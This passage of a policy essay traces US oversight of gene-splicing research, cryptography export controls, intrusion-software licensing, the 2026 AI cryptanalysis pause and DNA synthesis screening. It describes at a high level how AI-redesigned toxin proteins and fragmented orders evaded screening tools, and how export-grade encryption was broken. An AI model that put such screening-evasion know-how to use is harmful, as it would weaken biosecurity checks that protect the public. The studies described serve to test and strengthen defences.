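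Natural pathogens would thus come under the same policy as spliced ones. The Guidelines have imposed no duty on a laboratory culturing an unmodified dangerous bacterium, though they might require a committee's approval to move a harmless gene into a harmless microbe. After fifty years of experience, how an organism was made no longer seems a good guide to its danger. The new rules would let one committee member, or a few, approve several kinds of low-risk work, and would no longer cover modified plants (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH.

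NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) had scheduled the final version for the autumn. Comments closed on October 19, and in late November the draft was still under consideration. The final version would take effect six months after publication.

Both new policies still rely on federal funding. The NIH draft would apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH funds, even research that someone else pays for, and the July policy requires federally funded institutions to report privately funded gain-of-function work every year. Neither policy binds a company or foundation laboratory that receives no federal money. The July policy only "strongly encourages" such laboratories to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that refusing may affect their eligibility for grants later. It also acknowledges that stopping dangerous research by all US entities would require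 new legislation. NIH has asked the public how to encourage voluntary compliance.

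## Cryptography: review of research and export licences for products

Cryptographers, who design and attack methods of keeping messages secret, can do much of their work with pencil and paper, whereas biologists needed a laboratory and most needed a grant. This caused the US government little trouble until the 1970s, because hardly anyone outside it did serious work on cryptography. The expertise was in the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then, as Vermeer recounts, computer networks gave businesses a reason to want encryption, and academics with National Science Foundation grants invented a new kind.

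In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which they must first exchange by some safe route. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA. Each RSA user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that person, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. An eavesdropper trying to work out the second key from the first would have to split a very large number into its two prime factors, which was far beyond the computers of the time. These methods, known as public-key cryptography, later let people send card numbers safely to shops they had never dealt with before.

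Cryptography also threatened the NSA's ability to read foreign communications. The government first tried to control what researchers published, and later put most of its effort into controlling the products companies sold.

### Review of research

The NSA first tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptographic research. Control over funding had worked for recombinant DNA, but the NSA's attempt failed.

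In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that a coming symposium on cryptography could break the arms-export rules. Meyer worked for the NSA but did not mention it. Vermeer attributes the warning to the agency, while the NSA maintained that Meyer had acted on his own. The warning was legally plausible because the rules covered "technical data" about munitions, the munitions list included cryptography, and foreigners would attend the meeting. Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could protect students than professors, so at the symposium that October Hellman presented two students' papers while the students stood beside him. MIT stopped mailing a paper on RSA to readers of *Scientific American* who had requested it, then resumed a few months later. Prosecutors charged nobody. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that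 using the arms rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

Patent law gave the government another way to restrict cryptography. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, even when the work was privately funded. Anyone who disobeys risks two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device, and a group in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. Both went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months. In 1987 the patent office issued an order on a method of proving one's identity that Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel. They had already described the method at conferences,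 so the order could not keep it secret, and the government soon withdrew it.

By then the NSA had begun discussing the problem in public, which was new for it. Its director, Bobby Inman, began giving speeches, and in 1979 the agency opened talks with academics through the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education. In 1981 a study group convened by the council recommended voluntary pre-publication review. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts, and the agency would reply promptly and ask for changes where it saw a danger. A small panel would advise on disputes, but authors could ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even a voluntary system would restrain research for no proven benefit.

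Vermeer counts this as an early success because the two sides agreed that the government had a legitimate interest and agreed on its limits. Relations did improve, but it is harder to show that the review kept anything important out of print. It did not bind foreign authors, and one American case went badly. In 1989 Xerox asked the NSA about a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had stood in for at the symposium. The agency asked Xerox not to publish, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. But as with Stanley Cohen's plasmid, anyone who received the paper could copy it, and someone who had been sent it for review passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

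### Licences and weak keys

Export controls on products lasted longer than the review of research and affected far more people. Encryption hardware and software stayed on the US munitions list, alongside tanks and missiles, until the end of 1996. Companies needed a State Department licence to sell encryption products abroad, and the NSA advised on applications. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States.

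From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software if it used one of two accepted ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. The usual limit for public keys, which must be much longer to give the same protection, was 512 bits. The industry called such products "export-grade". Netscape, whose browser introduced many people to the web, made a version with strong encryption for North America and one with weak encryption for everyone else. Many Americans also ended up with the weak version because they could download it without confirming where they lived.

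The government also offered companies stronger encryption in return for access to the keys. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for telephones. Every chip held its own key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted that call's key, encrypted under the chip's own key. Police with legal authority to tap the line could ask both agencies for their halves, reconstruct the chip's key and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could get the chip's strong encryption while sending a false version of the data the police needed. Few people outside government bought a Clipper phone, and foreign customers had a reason not to, since the American government held the keys.

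Lotus Notes, an office program, used a subtler compromise in its international version from 1996. It had 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them, and attached the result to each message. This left the NSA only 40 bits to find, while everyone else had to find all 64. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but Swedish officials and members of parliament who used the program seem to have learned of it from a newspaper in 1997.

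### The arithmetic of key length

The number of bits matters because an attacker who knows of no flaw in a cipher can still try every key. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values:

2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion

2^56 = 72,057,594,037,927,936, or about 72 quadrillion

The second number is 65,536 times the first. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977 for commercial and unclassified use, had 56-bit keys. The time for a full search is the number of keys divided by the number an attacker can test per second, and on average the attacker finds the right key halfway through. Three public demonstrations in the 1990s give an idea of how fast attackers could test keys.

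| Search | Keys tested per second | Time for all 40-bit keys | Time for all 56-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995: about 120 workstations and a few larger computers in France | 850,000 | 15 days | 2,700 years |
| 1997: about 250 workstations at Berkeley | 28 million | 11 hours | 82 years |
| 1998: a purpose-built machine | 90 billion | 12 seconds | 9 days |

These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because the three searches attacked different ciphers and the 1998 machine could attack only DES. All three teams found their key before they had tried every possibility. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a message encrypted with Netscape's export version, using idle computers. Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, won a contest to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

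The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built the 1998 machine for less than $250,000, including design. The machine found a DES key in 56 hours. That March, Robert Litt, a Justice Department official, had told Congress that reading a single DES message had taken 14,000 computers four months. His description fit a volunteer effort in 1997 but was a poor guide to what an intelligence service could do. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977 that a government could build a machine to break DES for about $20 million.

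Encryption limited to a fixed number of bits became easier to break every year as computers became cheaper, while a user could avoid this with little effort by choosing a longer key. At the 1998 machine's speed, a search through all 128-bit keys would take about 120 quintillion years. Software that can handle 40-bit keys needs only small changes to handle 128-bit keys, so export-grade products were weak only because the law required it.

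### Why the product controls gave way

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption for their email. He gave it to friends, one of whom put it on American computer networks, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years for exporting a munition and dropped the matter in January 1996 without charges. By then people around the world were using copies of PGP that a conviction would not have removed.

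The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. When Phil Karn, an engineer, asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, the department ruled that the disk was a munition. Yet anyone who could type could copy the code from the book onto a disk. PGP's supporters did this on a larger scale. They printed its source code as books, in a typeface that was easy to scan, and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program. Officials distinguished between the two formats because a working file saves the recipient a step, which is also the reason for today's rule on gun files. But typing in a cipher takes an afternoon or two of dull work and far less skill than machining a gun.

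Foreign programmers could also write encryption themselves. Eric Young in Australia wrote SSLeay, a free library of encryption code that became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of these products had strong ciphers. In 2000 the US government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians to succeed DES.

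The courts also weakened the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function, a type of scrambling routine, into a cipher. Exporting a cipher required a licence, though exporting a hash function didn't, and the State Department told Bernstein he would need one to publish Snuffle. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the following year that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers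 use it to exchange ideas.

These cases leave open whether the government can restrict the publication of code, although people often cite them as proof that it cannot. In Bernstein's suit, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion for rehearing by a larger group of judges, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the suit ended without a binding appeal ruling. The Sixth Circuit accepted that code has a function as well as expressing ideas and that national security could justify some restrictions, then sent its case back to the lower court. Courts still have to weigh expression against function, as the Third Circuit did for gun files in 2026 and as some court will probably have to do for model weights.

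The National Research Council's 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, requested by Congress, perhaps did the most damage to the policy, although the council had no particular quarrel with it. Most of the committee's members had security clearances and received secret briefings, so officials could not easily argue that they would think differently if they knew what the government knew. According to Vermeer, the committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended loosening export controls gradually but not abolishing them.

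The government did roughly that, though more slowly than companies wanted:

- At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a system for recovering keys.
- In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products, a few months after the machine that broke DES had made them much less useful.
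- In January 2000 it allowed exports of any key length to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code publicly if they notified the government.

By then companies had lost sales, a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls, and the government was facing defeat in court. Vermeer largely blames the end of the conversation that had begun in 1979, after which companies felt shut out of the decisions. Better consultation might have brought reform sooner, but it is unlikely to have saved the 40-bit limit, because the government and the companies wanted incompatible things and foreign competitors were ready to supply whatever American firms could not.

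### The licensing that remains

Encryption was never fully removed from the export rules. The Commerce Department's list still covers products whose ciphers use keys longer than 56 bits, a threshold that remained after DES was retired. Exporters of most ordinary software classify their own products and, at most, send BIS a short annual report. More sensitive items, such as high-capacity network equipment, need a review before export, and some sales to foreign governments need a licence. Tighter rules also apply to tools for breaking encryption. Exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea remain heavily restricted.

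Export rules now treat public encryption source code almost like other published information, which is excluded from control. Since 2021, programmers have not had to notify anyone when they post code that uses standard ciphers. They must still email BIS and the NSA if the code uses a non-standard cipher, but they don't need permission.

The remaining export controls impose little burden and mostly provide the government with information about who makes which products. Prosecutors can also use them to charge anyone who supplies an embargoed military. The controls do not keep strong encryption from anyone with an internet connection.

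### What the controls achieved

Foreign spies and careful criminals could get strong encryption despite the export limits, as Vermeer says, and the NSA presumably expected this. But the agency also had a strong interest in the mass of ordinary traffic, which is easiest to read when encryption is weak or absent by default, so the limits should also be judged by their effect on that traffic. They probably had some success there. Vermeer, relying on the National Research Council, judges that they "very likely" limited the spread of strong encryption around the world.

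It is unclear how much the export restrictions limited the use of encryption. Most web pages were still sent unencrypted well into the 2010s, more than a decade after the restrictions had largely ended. Site owners had to buy certificates and configure them correctly, and many saw no reason to do so until free certificates became available and browsers began warning visitors about unprotected sites. Export law may therefore have delayed the spread of encryption by a few years, mainly in the 1990s. A few years of readable traffic could be very valuable to an intelligence agency, but the evidence needed to settle the question is classified.

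Vermeer finds some evidence that the export controls caused significant losses to the American software industry, and holds that they slowed the use of encryption inside the United States, where it was legal. The controls also led web servers and browsers of the 1990s to include an option to negotiate export-grade encryption, so that American products would work with foreign ones. Many kept the option long after anyone needed it.

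In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker sitting between a browser and a website force the connection to use an old export-grade 512-bit RSA key. By then anyone could break such a key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of secure websites accepted the weak keys, including the NSA's public site. In May another team disclosed Logjam, a similar problem with the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. It affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. Both flaws put people at risk years after the export limits had ended, including people in countries the limits had never targeted.

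Radio equipment lasts even longer than web software. In 2023, researchers disclosed weaknesses in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries. Vermeer connects these weaknesses to export-grade cryptography.

Because of the dispute, the NSA also lost much of the trust that Inman had built up. Officials continued their efforts after the export controls ended. Vermeer lists attempts to insert hidden weaknesses, or backdoors, into encryption standards, and continuing fights over messaging services whose operators cannot read the messages. A cryptographer who receives advice from the NSA now has to consider whether it serves the agency's job of protecting communications or its job of reading them.

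### Intrusion software

Governments tried to license another kind of security software in 2013, after reporters and researchers found that European companies, including Gamma Group and Hacking Team, were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. That December, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 states then coordinated their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list.

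The drafters knew about the encryption wars and tried to be careful. They defined intrusion software as a program that avoids detection or gets past a device's defences to extract data or take control. They applied the controls to systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and to the technology for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled so that a victim could send a copy to a researcher.

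The text still described routine security work. Researchers often have to write a program that exploits a flaw to prove it is real, and companies hire testers to break into their networks with the same sort of tools that attackers use. When BIS published a draft American rule in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to discuss flaws with its own foreign staff and with outside researchers. The deemed-export rule made this worse, since two colleagues of different nationalities in the same office could have needed a licence to discuss a flaw. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers would have revealed phone flaws so that manufacturers could fix them, because Japan's version of the rule made the results legally difficult to handle.

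BIS withdrew the draft within months, and the United States reopened talks with the other members. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt information shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. An American rule took effect in March 2022. It allows most cybersecurity exports without a licence but restricts sales to certain governments and to buyers who the seller knows, or has reason to know, will use the tools without authorisation.

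The final version of the intrusion software controls is much better because it depends more on who is buying and why. But it took more than eight years to produce, and the spyware trade grew in the meantime. In November 2021, the United States put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on a trade blacklist, which did not require a definition of intrusion software.

### The pause of 2026

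AI companies have published some of their work on breaking ciphers much as academics do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened form of AES, the successor to DES. Neither attack affected a system in use, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), was pleased because the world was already replacing its public-key ciphers with "post-quantum" ones. He thought this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", unless AI turned out to undermine every hard problem that the replacements might rely on.

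Other discoveries do concern systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and the US government's post-quantum standards are not affected. The weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum ciphers, which the company published openly on November 30. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

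Three days earlier, the NSA had publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and to make their systems able to change ciphers easily (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The announcement caused a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on digital signatures.

The joint statement does not mention any halt to research, but press reports do. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, one source said, and Google's came to a near standstill in November. VandeHei also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) but could not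 establish that every company complied.

The NSA is considering going further. According to Reuters, its proposals would give the agency a first look at any significant finding, limit what commercial users can do with the models, and require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be binding or which agency would enforce them. The first look resembles the 1981 review, except that it might not be voluntary. The clearances would be a bigger change, because they would control who may do the research as well as who may read it. They would exclude many of the foreign specialists American AI companies employ, and one source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

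The pause has a justification that did not exist in 1977, because these weaknesses were found with unreleased models that very few companies have, whereas Hellman's students needed only paper. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the main encryption systems but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. A pause would limit what could be stolen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the government's authority in a podcast on December 6, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

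Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues against slowing the work. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so halting those attempts would leave users relying on ciphers that nobody has properly tested against AI. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep mathematics to themselves. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her position is common among cryptographers. The joint statement cites her argument with approval,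 which is odd if both companies behind the statement have stopped the research.

The historical record only partly supports Soghoian's remark. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in secret in the early 1970s, and the Stanford and MIT teams rediscovered them within about four years. But when IBM researchers found differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, while designing DES in 1974, they kept it secret at the NSA's request, and no one published it until about 1990. A secret in cryptography can last sixteen years if few people are looking for it, but in December 2026 a great many are looking, with tools that improve every few months, and they know from the NSA's own announcement that there is something to find.

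Goldwasser's distinction therefore seems right for most of this work. Keeping the details of a known weakness private protects people while they replace the affected systems, and it hinders other researchers fairly little. Stopping the search mainly protects against theft, which the companies could also address with better security, and it leaves defenders not knowing what else they need to replace. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

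## DNA synthesis: screening orders at the supplier

A programmer can write strong encryption at home, but a biologist who wants a particular gene usually buys it from a company. The biologist uploads the sequence as text, and the company builds the DNA chemically and posts it within days. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and T, and many genes are about a thousand nucleotides long. The chemistry for building such chains is decades old, and anyone can download the genomes of many dangerous viruses. But making long, accurate DNA takes specialised machines and skilled staff, so most laboratories order it.

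Governments can therefore leave the method unrestricted and have DNA synthesis companies check each order. *Emerging Technology*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that an order reveals both the buyer and what they want. IFP considers synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene against the misuse of biology.

The worry dates from 2002, when three scientists at Stony Brook in New York announced they had made infectious poliovirus from purchased DNA, without starting from live virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, recount that the result did not surprise virologists. Two decades earlier David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on gene splicing, had shown with a student that DNA copied from poliovirus could make cells produce the virus. The Stony Brook team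 needed only a published sequence and a mail-order supplier. In 2018 a Canadian team published a method for building horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, which many experts had thought too difficult.

### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a university virologist orders part of a gene from a listed virus to develop a vaccine. The supplier's software compares overlapping stretches of the sequence, traditionally 200 nucleotides long, with databases of known DNA.

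The software also compares the proteins that the DNA would produce. Cells read DNA in groups of three nucleotides, each of which specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Different groups can specify the same amino acid, so two rather different stretches of DNA can produce an identical protein. Reading could start at any of three positions on either of DNA's two strands, so the software translates all six possibilities. Under the "best match" rule in the US guidance of 2010, it flags the order if the closest known sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism matches equally well.

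*Beyond sequence similarity* says screening is meant to be a rule-out test that confirms with high confidence that an order is safe. In practice, the software can rule out only known sequences of concern (stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) and their close variants.

The supplier also checks the customer. For every order, it confirms the customer's name, institution and delivery address and checks government lists of prohibited buyers. Staff watch for warning signs, such as an odd payment method or a project that does not fit the buyer's job. If the software has flagged the sequence, the supplier asks what it is for and asks for evidence that the work is real. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* puts the cost of these checks at £0.95 per gene-length order and names cost as a major barrier to wider screening. Even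 this small amount matters because the price of DNA has fallen steadily while the price of an expert's time has not.

A human expert then reviews the flagged order and accepts it, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it. The virologist will probably get the gene, since vaccine and diagnostic work often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens. Under US guidance, a supplier that can't resolve its doubts should contact the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Companies find this step hard because customers expect them to keep orders confidential.

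Finally, the supplier files the order, the screening result and its correspondence. Members of the main industry group keep these records for eight years. The 2010 guidance set that period to match the time prosecutors have to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful reason.

SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, encrypts both the customer's order and the screening database before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design secret and prevents anyone from using the database to look up dangerous sequences.

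### False alarms, missed matches and short sequences

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tested six screening tools on 999 DNA fragments, each 200 nucleotides long. About half came from genes that help regulated bacteria and viruses cause disease, and the rest from harmless microbes. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool caught at least 95 percent of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97 percent of all fragments correctly. Of the dangerous fragments, 43 were each missed by at least one tool, and 33 of the harmless ones each raised a false alarm in at least one. A majority vote of the six tools would have classified every fragment correctly. But NIST had chosen clear cases, so real orders should be harder.

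Many of the errors were disagreements about what counts as dangerous. One tool cleared a gene from the bacterium that causes tularaemia because the gene does routine metabolic work and many harmless bacteria have a version of it. NIST had counted the gene as dangerous because the bacterium infects less well without it. About half of the false alarms involved *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that the 1976 safety rules relied on, because it has close relatives that cause serious food poisoning. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* argues that a definition has to be precise enough for different organisations to reach the same decision, because otherwise nobody can test a screening tool fairly or enforce a rule that requires screening.

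False alarms are a security problem as well as an expense. If one order in 1,000 contained a sequence of concern, a tool that flagged 1 percent of harmless orders would raise about ten false alarms for every true one. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may get tired and miss a real one.

Screening software examines only sequences above a minimum length. A stretch of 50 nucleotides specifies only 16 amino acids, and harmless organisms are more likely to share a short stretch with a dangerous one, so a longer minimum produces fewer false alarms. But biologists routinely join short pieces of DNA into long ones, so a buyer could order pieces too short for the software to examine. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had 78 nucleotides of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London under an invented company name. The fragment was harmless because it was a tiny part of a genome of about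 185,000 nucleotides, but suppliers did not then screen orders that short.

In 2024, Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues at MIT ran a harder test. They placed disguised orders for pieces of DNA from which a skilled person could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to provide them. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry group which included 12 of those suppliers, called the study misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories. This is a reasonable defence of the customer checks, but it does not explain why the software passed the sequences. It also assumes that someone with a respected employer is safe, but the FBI traced the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at an army laboratory.

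### Proteins redesigned by AI

Software that looks for resemblance can miss a protein that does the same job but looks different. Since about 2022, AI tools have been able to design such proteins, mostly for medicines and industrial enzymes. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft used openly available tools to write thousands of variants of ricin, a potent poison. They aimed to keep each protein's shape and active parts while changing most of the rest, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares to paraphrasing a sentence. When they ran the variants through the screening systems of two large DNA suppliers, the systems did not detect them.

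The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in *Science* that October. The team generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and tested them on four screening tools. Thousands got through. Before publishing, the team told the tools' developers, as security researchers do with software flaws, and helped them write updates. The updated tools missed about 3 percent of the variants that looked most likely to work.

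Nobody made any of these proteins, so the study measured only what the screening software could recognise, not what an attacker could build. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to test whether such redesigns still function. Its results suggested that current tools may not be able to produce a protein that both works and differs enough from the original to escape the updated screens.

Much the same team then asked whether cutting a redesigned sequence into pieces would hide it. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, took 5,505 sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole. They cut each into overlapping fragments of eight lengths, from 25 to 200 nucleotides, which gave about 700,000 fragments, and did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. They counted a sequence as flagged if a tool flagged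 any of its fragments, and scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flagged, TN is the number of harmless sequences it cleared, FP is the number of harmless sequences it flagged, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1.

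Two of the tools did about as well on 50-nucleotide fragments as on whole sequences. The third missed more dangerous sequences as the fragments got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better. At 50 nucleotides, the tools' scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, a wide spread for products that suppliers might regard as interchangeable.

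These results are encouraging, but the researchers had chosen sequences that most of the tools could already recognise, so the test could not show how many redesigned proteins escape detection. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make or use the tools. The researchers acknowledge that detection fails once a design differs enough from anything in nature, and they expect AI tools to get better at producing such designs. Software that predicts what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, is not yet ready for use. Even that software might not work on a sequence of only 50 nucleotides, and a supplier would have to look at the customer's identity and other orders.

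### From voluntary screening to a condition of funding

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, a DNA supplier near Seattle, agreed to try software that compared orders with the genomes of listed pathogens. In 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of smallpox a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that a routine order could involve them in a crime. They formed associations partly to prevent misuse and partly to get sensible rules before something went wrong.

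Competition nearly weakened the screening standard. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed checking orders automatically, without expert review, against a selected list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the companies withdrew the plan within months. Both helped found the IGSC that November, and the group's first protocol required a human expert to review possible matches.

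The US government's 2010 guidance was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. Officials conceded that their 200-nucleotide minimum was arbitrary, and declined to produce a database of dangerous sequences because nobody could yet say reliably which sequences make an organism dangerous. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers complied. It added that federal grantees bought so much of the DNA sold in the United States that requiring them to use compliant suppliers would give companies a strong incentive to comply. NIH had made its grantees follow rules on gene splicing since 1976, but the government did not apply this kind of funding condition to DNA orders until 2024.

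| Rules | Who had to comply | Shortest sequence to detect | Check on suppliers | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody (advice to sellers) | 200 nucleotides | None | 8 years |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody (advice to sellers, users and machine makers) | 50 | None | 3 years, or 8 if possible |
| 2024 framework | Buyers with federal life-science funding | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | Supplier's own statement | 3 years |
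| 2026 policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding | 50 | Testing and verification by NIST | 8 years |

The 2024 framework took effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed the order that ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that, in the meantime, laboratories were unsure whether the 2023 guidance still applied or no guidance did.

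### The policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified companies, which it calls Adherent Suppliers. The same rule covers purchases of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

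*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological risks, describes the conditions for certified suppliers. A certified supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years. When a screener flags an order, it will notify the FBI or another federal agency itself, without relying on the supplier to do so.

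Suppliers can no longer vouch for their own screening, which is the biggest change. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to evade their checks. Because the four tools performed so unevenly on short fragments, this testing probably matters more than the lower minimum length.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the institution, which gives universities a reason to control purchasing centrally. Compliance affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The requirements take effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

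Benchtop synthesizers need their own rule because checking the buyer at the time of sale can't establish what the machine will make three years later. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that these machines could let users bypass sequence screening, customer checks and any monitoring across orders. The 2024 framework covered the sale of the machines. NSTM-6 also requires a new machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify. The check a supplier would otherwise make then happens in the customer's laboratory, and its value will depend on how well manufacturers protect the machines from tampering.

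### What the policy leaves out

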